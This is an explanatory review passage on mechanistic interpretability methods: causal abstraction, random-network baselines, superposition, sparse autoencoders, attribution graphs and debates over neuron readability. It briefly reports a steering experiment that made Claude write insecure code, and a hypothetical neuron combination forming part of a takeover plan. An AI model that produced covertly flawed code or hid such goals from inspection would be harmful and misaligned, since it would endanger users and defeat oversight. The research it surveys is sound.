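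Merullo and colleagues also used ablation to find out when models need their feed-forward parts. One task was to name an object's colour in the same format as an example. If the example answer was "Silver", the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown", which was not in the prompt. If it was "silver", the model only had to copy "brown". Removing 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward parts, which contain 39 billion weights, reduced accuracy by 17% when copying was enough, but by 73%, to almost nothing, when the model had to transform the word. So models seem to rely on feed-forward parts to retrieve something from training, and can copy from the prompt largely with attention. Early decoding is consistent with this, because when the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16 without "Poland" coming first.

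I think the vector experiment is strong evidence against a purely country-by-country account, because I wouldn't expect a vector that only encoded "Warsaw follows these words" to make "Beijing" a more likely output.

A success rate of 21.3% is also far from a general rule, and Merullo and colleagues got it after testing which layers to replace. The pattern did not appear for relations that are not one-to-one, such as a country and its language or a person and their nationality. In GPT-J the capital-city vector had only a weak effect, although *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports examples in which a different vector worked on the same model. In one of them, GPT-J completed "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" with Florence on its own and with Rome when the vector was added.

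### Matching a network to an algorithm

The capital-city study tested one step. To claim that a network follows a whole algorithm, researchers use *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing those states has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the version most interpretability researchers use, and Sutter and colleagues set it out formally.

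Take a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, so that some part of it holds the subtotal a + b. To test this, researchers run the network on two inputs, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, 6, 1. They copy the activations of the suspected part from the second run into the first. This is an *interchange intervention*. In the algorithm, the same swap replaces the subtotal 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 6 = 10, and adding the original c gives 10 + 3 = 13. So the network should now output 13, which is the right answer to neither sum. Other hypotheses about the same part predict other outputs:

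| What the part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 13 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + c | 7 |
| a alone | 9 |
| the finished total | 11 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Researchers need to choose inputs for which the two hypotheses predict different outputs. If the second input had been 4, 6, 6, then a + b and b + c would both have predicted 13, and the swap could not have distinguished them. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

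A network rarely represents a subtotal in a few dedicated neurons. *Distributed alignment search*, also from Geiger and colleagues, looks for it in combinations of neurons. The method rotates the space of activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the swaps succeed most often. Like a probe, the rotation is trained to find what researchers are looking for.

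### Dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots separately without correcting for the number of tests. For example, if one in twenty tests on pure noise gives a false alarm, 10,000 tests give about 500.

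*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to networks. In place of the salmon, the researchers used a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove those weak correlations, but the problem with the probes is harder to fix. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers were beginning to do better than the copies.

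A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, and its random layers scramble those vectors without erasing the difference. The probe can then learn which vectors go with good film reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

The same comparison can show how much a trained network adds. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations. The salmon paper repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and scored the probes with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The word vectors alone gave about 0.45. With random layers on top, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the gap was statistically clear by the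 end. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but anyone who reported only the final score would have credited them with much that was already in the word vectors.

The paper collects similar results for other methods. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find plausible features in random transformers, and have also found plausible circuits and causal abstractions in random networks, so methods that use interventions can also give misleading results.

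### Several explanations for one network

Even when a trained network performs its task correctly, the evidence may fit more than one explanation of how it does so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives a 0 or a 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either part alone would produce the same output, so a circuit through A and a circuit through B explain the network's behavior equally well.

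Suppose a network uses two parts, A and B, and each can produce the correct output alone. If researchers delete either one, the output stays correct, so the other alone seems to explain it. The true explanation includes both parts, but preferring the simplest explanation rules it out and leaves a tie between A and B. This is a problem for explanatory virtues such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, because no preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie.

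A better experiment can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the input is 0 and the researchers force A to 1. The network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 instead also gives 1, which rules out the claim that only A matters. The explanation that includes both parts is consistent with both results.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in trained networks. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms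 and searched for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 places altogether.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but nobody can list all their circuits to check whether the same effect occurs.

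The totals probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter. But two different algorithms both passed the interchange test perfectly, and that result is harder to dismiss.

The importance of a tie between explanations depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to control a network can use whichever explanation works. But a tie is a failure for someone who wants to know whether a network adds as people do, because they need to know which algorithm it uses.

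### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear maps between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues dropped this restriction and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

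The proof's main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then use them to look up a + b for that input and label the result the network's subtotal, even though the map does all the adding. The proof also assumes that every layer has some setting of its activations that produces each possible output, so after a swap the map can pick a setting that produces the algorithm's answer.

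They then tried this in practice on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, which only the larger models ever learn to do. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on examples kept out of the map's training, using models with random weights that can't do the task at all.

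Linear maps were more informative. In the model with 410 million weights, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but relying only on them assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is not stored that way. Researchers who use only linear maps may therefore miss real variables, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

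The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unfamiliar inputs. In one of the smaller experiments, even the flexible maps stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms, apparently because they were not powerful enough. So flexible maps can be useful, but a high score means little unless the same kind of map fails on a random network.

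Linear interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues found that patching a subspace of the activations can activate a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, but through that pathway instead of the one the network normally uses. Defenders of the method replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the network. That is true, but it doesn't establish how the network works without intervention.

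### Better controls

The most direct remedy is to run the whole analysis again on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, it is about 0.01.

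Researchers should choose the control to suit the claim. Randomising all the network's weights shows whether training mattered. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers, as in the geography experiment, shows what the layers add. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe could have fitted arbitrary labels. Many of these checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the network and can often reuse saved activations.

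A wrong explanation of a trained network can easily pass a comparison with a random network, which shows only that the finding is not an accident of the architecture. Researchers also need to test rival hypotheses on inputs for which they make different predictions, like the numbers in the addition example. If two explanations pass every test, researchers should report both.

Researchers should also report how uncertain their numbers are. Papers usually give interchange accuracy as a single figure, although it comes from a sample of input pairs and often from a search with a random starting point. If 90 of 100 swaps succeed, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is about 83% to 94%. Repeating the analysis with different prompts and starting points would show how much the accuracy changes with them.

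The salmon paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies that people reinvented for one method at a time. This is its answer to researchers who would say that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. It also exempts exploratory work, which seems right. Merullo and colleagues first noticed the capital-city mechanism while studying something else, and requiring p-values at that point would not have helped.

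Predicting what a network will do in new situations is an especially valuable way to test a hypothesis about it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. The new situations have to differ enough from the old ones, because Sutter and colleagues' maps worked perfectly on new sentences of the kind they had been trained on, even when the networks had learned nothing. Merullo and colleagues took a vector from a question about Poland and tested it on nonsense text and on US states, which is much harder to pass by accident.

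Finally, researchers can test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Someone could set the weights of a small network by hand so that one neuron computes a + b and a later one adds c. A method that reports b + c is wrong, and so is one that finds nothing, though a test on random networks can't reveal that second failure. Training a network on a known task isn't enough, because researchers may still not know how it does the task, as was the case with the XOR networks. A method that fails on a hand-built network is probably not worth using. One that succeeds may still struggle with trained networks, which can have redundant pathways that hand-built ones lack unless someone adds them.

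## What are the basic parts of a network's computation?

Every experiment in the last section acted on some part of a network, such as a vector, a layer or a few rotated coordinates. Researchers had to choose that part before they could test it. A poor choice can hide a simple mechanism by splitting it across several parts, even if researchers describe each part accurately.

The architecture specifies a network's neurons and attention heads, so anyone can list them, but researchers have to look for directions in the space of activations. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, so people who disagree about what the parts are will also identify different circuits.

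### Neurons and attention heads

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that takes in numbers from several other units and puts out one number. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward part, or about 459,000 in total.

Some neurons have an obvious function. InceptionV1, a Google image network from 2014, contains neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. According to *Curve Detectors*, these neurons have no meaningful second function. They also fire weakly for edges and angles, but this is a result of how the network detects curves. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, that responds to Spider-Man, to spiders and to the written word "spider". But according to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP models represent the vast majority of the people they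 recognise with combinations of neurons rather than one neuron each.

Other neurons, called *polysemantic*, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of ResNet50, another image network. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

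A single neuron may not mean anything on its own. A network's activations form a vector, with each neuron's activation as one coordinate, and rotating the axes gives the same vector different coordinates. Suppose a network represents cats and cars along two perpendicular directions, and the axes of its two neurons lie at 45° to both. A cat then produces activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and a car produces 0.71 and −0.71. The first neuron responds equally to cats and cars, although the network keeps the two separate.

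Feed-forward neurons are still special, because the network applies its cut-off, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each neuron separately. If two neurons receive 1 and −1, the cut-off leaves 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45° first gives the same vector the coordinates 1.41 and 0, which the cut-off leaves unchanged. The choice of axes therefore changes the computation, which gives some reason to expect training to line features up with neurons. The residual stream has no such cut-off, so there is much less reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

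Attention heads are also natural units, because each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so researchers can separate its direct contribution exactly. Elhage and colleagues used this in small models to work out how an induction head finds the token to copy. In a text that mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a head in an early layer adds information at the token "Curie" that the previous token was "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, a head in a later layer matches it with that information, attends to "Curie" and copies it as the prediction. Neither head can do this alone, so the natural unit here is a circuit of two heads. But a head can also do different jobs on different texts, and several heads can share one job, so heads have the same problem as neurons.

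### Three features in two neurons

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues developed this explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with five concepts in two neurons, but three concepts are enough.

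The activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one neuron on each axis. In this plane, three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, can represent cats, cars and clocks. To read off a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the results. If only one feature is active, the reading is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow being read, which is 1 for the same arrow and −0.5 for the other two. If two features are active, their arrows add, and so do the readings.

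| Active features | Reading for cats | Reading for cars | Reading for clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cats and cars | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cats, cars and clocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero removes the interference. When two are active, both readings fall to half their correct strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so the network gives the same output as when none are active.

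The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active together in about 1% of the cases where any are active. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57%. Most things that a language model could represent are absent from most sentences, so it is reasonable to assume that features are sparse. More dimensions also help. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream, a feature along one random direction typically changes the reading along another by only about 0.016 of its own strength, so a network can store many more than 4,096 features if it tolerates a little noise.

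Neurons in such a network have to be polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to more than one thing. If the cat arrow points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and clocks, and the vertical neuron has an activation of 0 for cats, 0.87 for cars and −0.87 for clocks.

Overlapping directions exist in real language models. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream only 1,600 numbers wide, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. The models represented every token, and the overlaps between token vectors were inversely proportional to the model's width, as the researchers' theory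 predicted. This result about token vectors doesn't show why a neuron in the middle of a network responds to two things.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing superposition, a proposed cause, with the polysemanticity that researchers observe. In the rotated cats and cars example, both neurons were polysemantic, but there was no superposition because there were as many neurons as features. Polysemanticity can also arise by accident during training. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* cites work on "incidental polysemanticity", in which the random starting weights leave some neurons with more than one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still describes superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

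### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. The standard tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, which has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

feature strengths = cut-off(encoder weights × (activations − offset) + thresholds)

rebuilt activations = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + offset

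The encoder computes which features are present and how strongly. Its cut-off sets negative results to zero, and its thresholds, usually negative, remove small readings that are probably interference. The decoder contains the dictionary, which has one direction per feature, and adds up the directions of the active features. The offset represents a typical activation vector, so the features only need to represent departures from it.

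Researchers train both parts to reduce a loss:

loss = squared distance between real and rebuilt activations + λ × sum of feature strengths

The squared distance grows when the autoencoder loses information. Minimizing it alone would be useless, because a dictionary with more directions than the activations have dimensions can copy them perfectly in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The other term adds a penalty for every active feature, so training favors explanations that use few features. The number λ (lambda) sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Researchers also fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty. Otherwise, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions enormous.

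Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three arrows. For a cat alone, the encoder outputs 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the cut-off changes these to 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the cat vector exactly. For a cat and a car together, the values after the cut-off are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features are active, but the decoder rebuilds the vector at half its length. Doubling the values would fix this, but a cat alone would then give 2 instead of 1.

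The sparsity penalty also biases feature strengths downward. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a lone cat at strength f is (1 − f)² + 0.1 × f, which is lowest at f = 0.95, slightly below the true strength of 1. Newer versions avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Anthropic applied the method to a tiny language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main products, in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, notes that Anthropic also checked individual neurons and found them harder to interpret than the features. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes a feature, one of millions, that stood for unsafe code. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude wrote code with a security flaw, and when they suppressed it, Claude wrote harmless code. When they strengthened another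 feature, which stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026).

These experiments show that the directions affect the output in ways that fit their labels. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of representations doesn't explain the computations that use them. Olah, who led the work, has also said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

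### Does the dictionary list real parts?

Sparse autoencoders had several disappointing results in 2025. The DeepMind team's classifiers, for example, had failed to do better on unfamiliar data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including conditions that should have favoured the autoencoders, such as few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. Plain prompting was best for steering. For detection, the autoencoders did worse than a very simple method that subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average activations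 with it.

A classifier test isn't quite the right test of whether a feature is real, because the simple methods get labelled examples of the concept being tested, while the autoencoder has to build its dictionary without information about which concept that will be. This disadvantage matters less for exploring a model than for building a lie detector.

Instability is more worrying for a theory of basic parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. This is a reason to doubt that autoencoders reliably find a network's basic parts.

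Defenders can reply that a model may contain millions of features, and that each run finds a different sample of real ones. That could explain part of the result, but it would also mean that no single dictionary is a complete list of the network's parts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activations. Researchers have also found plausible features in transformers with random weights, so a readable label doesn't show that training produced the feature. Claflin says in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders consistently fail to remove polysemanticity even when they reconstruct activations well.

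The method remains popular. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, lists autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Some of the trouble may come from assuming that a feature is a single direction. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a recent "geometric turn" away from this assumption. Months lie on a circle in Llama, and Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* adds other examples, including smooth curves for years in history and surfaces that arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness. An autoencoder can only cover a circle with a separate direction for each stretch. Two runs may divide the same circle at different places, and their dictionaries would then disagree.

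### From features to circuits

A dictionary of features lists the parts of a network's computation but doesn't show how they connect. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers produced diagrams called *attribution graphs*, which show these connections for individual prompts.

They began with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. While an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward part's output from its input. It also uses only a few features at a time, and these features can stand in for the feed-forward neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, they also fixed the attention patterns at their values from the real run and added a correction wherever the substitute's output differed from Claude's.

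With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later one is easy to calculate:

effect of A on B = strength of A × (match between the direction A writes and the direction B reads)

A positive number means A helps to activate B, and a negative number means it suppresses B. The full graph is far too large to read, so a program deletes the links that contribute little to the output. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

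In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph contains these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate features that make the name of some capital more likely as the next word.
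3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features that make "Austin" more likely.

A weaker link runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the real Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed the Texas ones. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic's interpretability team compares such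 tests to studying a mouse by switching off a part of it and seeing whether the animal stops doing what you think the part is for.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and most of what people have read about it concerns those prompts. Even for these, Lindsey and colleagues say that they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graph also doesn't show why any attention head attended to "Dallas", because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. It shows only that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence.

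### The cat and car neuron

Transcoders and autoencoders are worth the effort mainly if the neurons themselves are unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable.

Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view, that networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron in InceptionV1, number 55 in layer 4e, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also described a pure car detector whose output the next layer spread over several neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs. The article became a standard source for this view.

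Six years later Cammarata looked at the cat and car pictures again and asked what single feature they might share. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, like the outline of a cat's pointed face or a car seen from the front. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to the list, and says rounded shapes have the opposite effect on the neuron. Cammarata interprets many other neurons in the network the same way. He counts more than a hundred that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which would also explain why a car detector feeds neurons that respond to dogs.

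The new examples support the V-shape hypothesis, because nobody would predict pool tables from "cats and cars". A stronger test would have people write down the hypothesis first, then predict the neuron's activations on images they hadn't seen. Anyone who looks at two groups of pictures for long enough will find something they share, and "pointed" can describe many shapes. Cat legs, from the 2020 description, are less obviously pointed than cat faces.

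Many neurons have related meanings that no single description covers. Cammarata explains these by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that branch off from earlier ones. In one of his examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step is reasonable.

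In superposition, a network puts unrelated features together because they are rarely active at the same time, whereas in recursive generalization it puts features together because it treats them as similar. Passages of the essay quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter describe another neuron that Cammarata at first took for an arbitrary mixture. It fired on "pr", on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses, and on some Bengali. The strings turned out to encode words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

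*Signal in the Noise* provides earlier evidence that points the same way. It reports that some seemingly unrelated concepts interfere with each other inside models, and that interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small models also worked on larger models from other families. There would be little reason to expect this if every network packed its features at random. But the result doesn't refute superposition, because networks trained on similar text could learn to pack their features in similar ways.

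### From 1.7% to 90%

The numbers in the essay got more attention than the V shape did. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in 2023 that could explain about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2026 he used modern AI tools to help audit a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, and estimated that about 70% have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

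The figures 1.7, 70 and 90 measure different things, so they can't be read as progress on a single scale. In the 2023 project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*) showed GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to guess the neuron's activation at each token of other texts. The score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. The explanations for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variation in activation.

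That count was generous because the test texts for each neuron included some on which it fired especially strongly. With the same model and explanations but only random texts, 732 neurons passed, or 0.2%, a seventh as many.

The 2026 audits tested whether a neuron has one main meaning, allowing for related offshoots. A neuron can pass this test and fail the 2023 test, because "responds to V shapes" may be the right description of it and still be a poor guide to whether its activation on a given picture is 2 or 5. A neuron could also have failed in 2023 because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation of it, which supports Cammarata's complaint about tools. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons have one meaning.

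The Qwen figure also comes from a much newer model and counts poles instead of whole neurons. A *pole* is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains. In models like Qwen, each neuron multiplies two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two ends can have different functions. If a neuron responded to lipstick at one end and wild boars at the other, an audit of neurons would count it as one polysemantic neuron, but an audit of poles would count it as two clean poles. HeadTopics adds that the shares depend on the thresholds chosen.

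For GPT-2 XL at least, the model is the same, and the sample of 500 is large enough that sampling error alone would put the true share between about 66% and 74%. Most of the uncertainty comes from judging what counts as one meaning. To test this, the same judges could apply the same rule to a mix of neurons and random directions in GPT-2 XL, without knowing which were which. If half of the random directions also seemed to have one main meaning, the 70% for neurons would be much less impressive.

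### What clean neurons would leave unexplained

Neel Nanda thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Part of this dispute is about words. If a network treats "diy" and "do it yourself" as similar, it seems fair to count them as one meaning. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so the theory needs a limit on how distant a related concept can be before it counts as a separate meaning.

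His worry about completeness is harder to answer. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. CLIP already uses combinations of neurons to recognise most people, since it has no dedicated neurons for them.

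Weak activations raise a similar problem. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same clear reason, and at 0.1 on all the others. Over a thousand tokens, the strong activation contributes 10 and the weak ones add up to about 100. Explaining only the strong activations would therefore miss most of the neuron's total output. Researchers would have to remove the weak activations to test whether they matter.

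Cammarata responds to such doubts by arguing that understanding one part of a network makes other parts easier to understand. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every solved word limits the words that cross it, and argues that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to extract one vague concept such as "deception". His most ambitious claim, which he calls highly speculative, is that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what the field needs.

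Other researchers had returned to neurons before him. In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published automatically written descriptions of every feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with separate ones for positive and negative activations. In a 2026 study from the same lab, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They traced circuits directly on neurons, without a second network. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also repeated the question about cities, states and capitals. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

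This supports treating neurons as units more strongly than the audits do, because it tests what the neurons do together. It also doesn't require each neuron to have one meaning, since a circuit can be sparse even if some of its neurons do other things on other texts.

The audits still need an independent check. Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper detailing the language-model experiments, and other groups would need those details to apply his scoring rule. A HeadTopics article that mentions the essay's 30 October revision still describes the findings as unverified and not yet peer-reviewed.

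Even a successful replication would cover only part of a transformer. The residual stream has no neurons, and attention heads select what to read by comparing whole vectors. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single method will work best for every part, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers the feed-forward parts fairly sparse and already tractable. In the residual stream, he expects researchers to look for small groups of dimensions, such as one group for a rabbit with its ears and face in different places. For attention, he favours *parameter decomposition*, which splits the weights themselves into simpler pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input.

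## Why does training produce the mechanisms it does?

Suppose researchers settled the dispute about neurons and features and listed every circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The list would show that Llama adds months using the same circular representations it uses for ordinary numbers, but not why it learned to do this, whether a model trained on other text would do the same, or what engineers could change in training to get a different result. Similarly, naturalists before Darwin had detailed catalogues of species but no good account of why those species existed.

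In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (September 2025), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticizes most of her colleagues for studying how a finished model works without asking why it works that way. Adapting a famous remark about evolution, she says, "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." For example, researchers might find a neuron that is active when a model is about to write French, and show that increasing its activation produces more French. They would still not know why the model has such a neuron, and Saphra thinks they need to know this to predict what the model will do in future.

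Researchers can also get evidence from watching a mechanism form that they can't get from a finished network. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time, and a change to training that delays one should delay the other.

### A physics to go with the biology

The most ambitious proposal for explaining training is *learning mechanics*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging and that it resembles the branches of physics called mechanics. Just as forces move objects through space, the slopes of the loss move a network through the space of its possible weights until it settles where the loss is low. Engineers know the equations of motion because they write them, but the number of interacting weights makes a theory difficult.

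They offer five lines of evidence:

- *Solvable cases.* For some very simple networks, theorists can calculate the whole course of training.
- *Limits.* Very large systems can be easier to describe if you treat them as infinite. The gas law PV = nRT assumes infinitely many molecules but works for a real tank of gas. Infinitely wide networks train in one of two ways, depending on how much theorists shrink the starting weights as the width grows. In the "lazy" regime, the hidden activations hardly change. In the "rich" regime they do, and the network learns new features.
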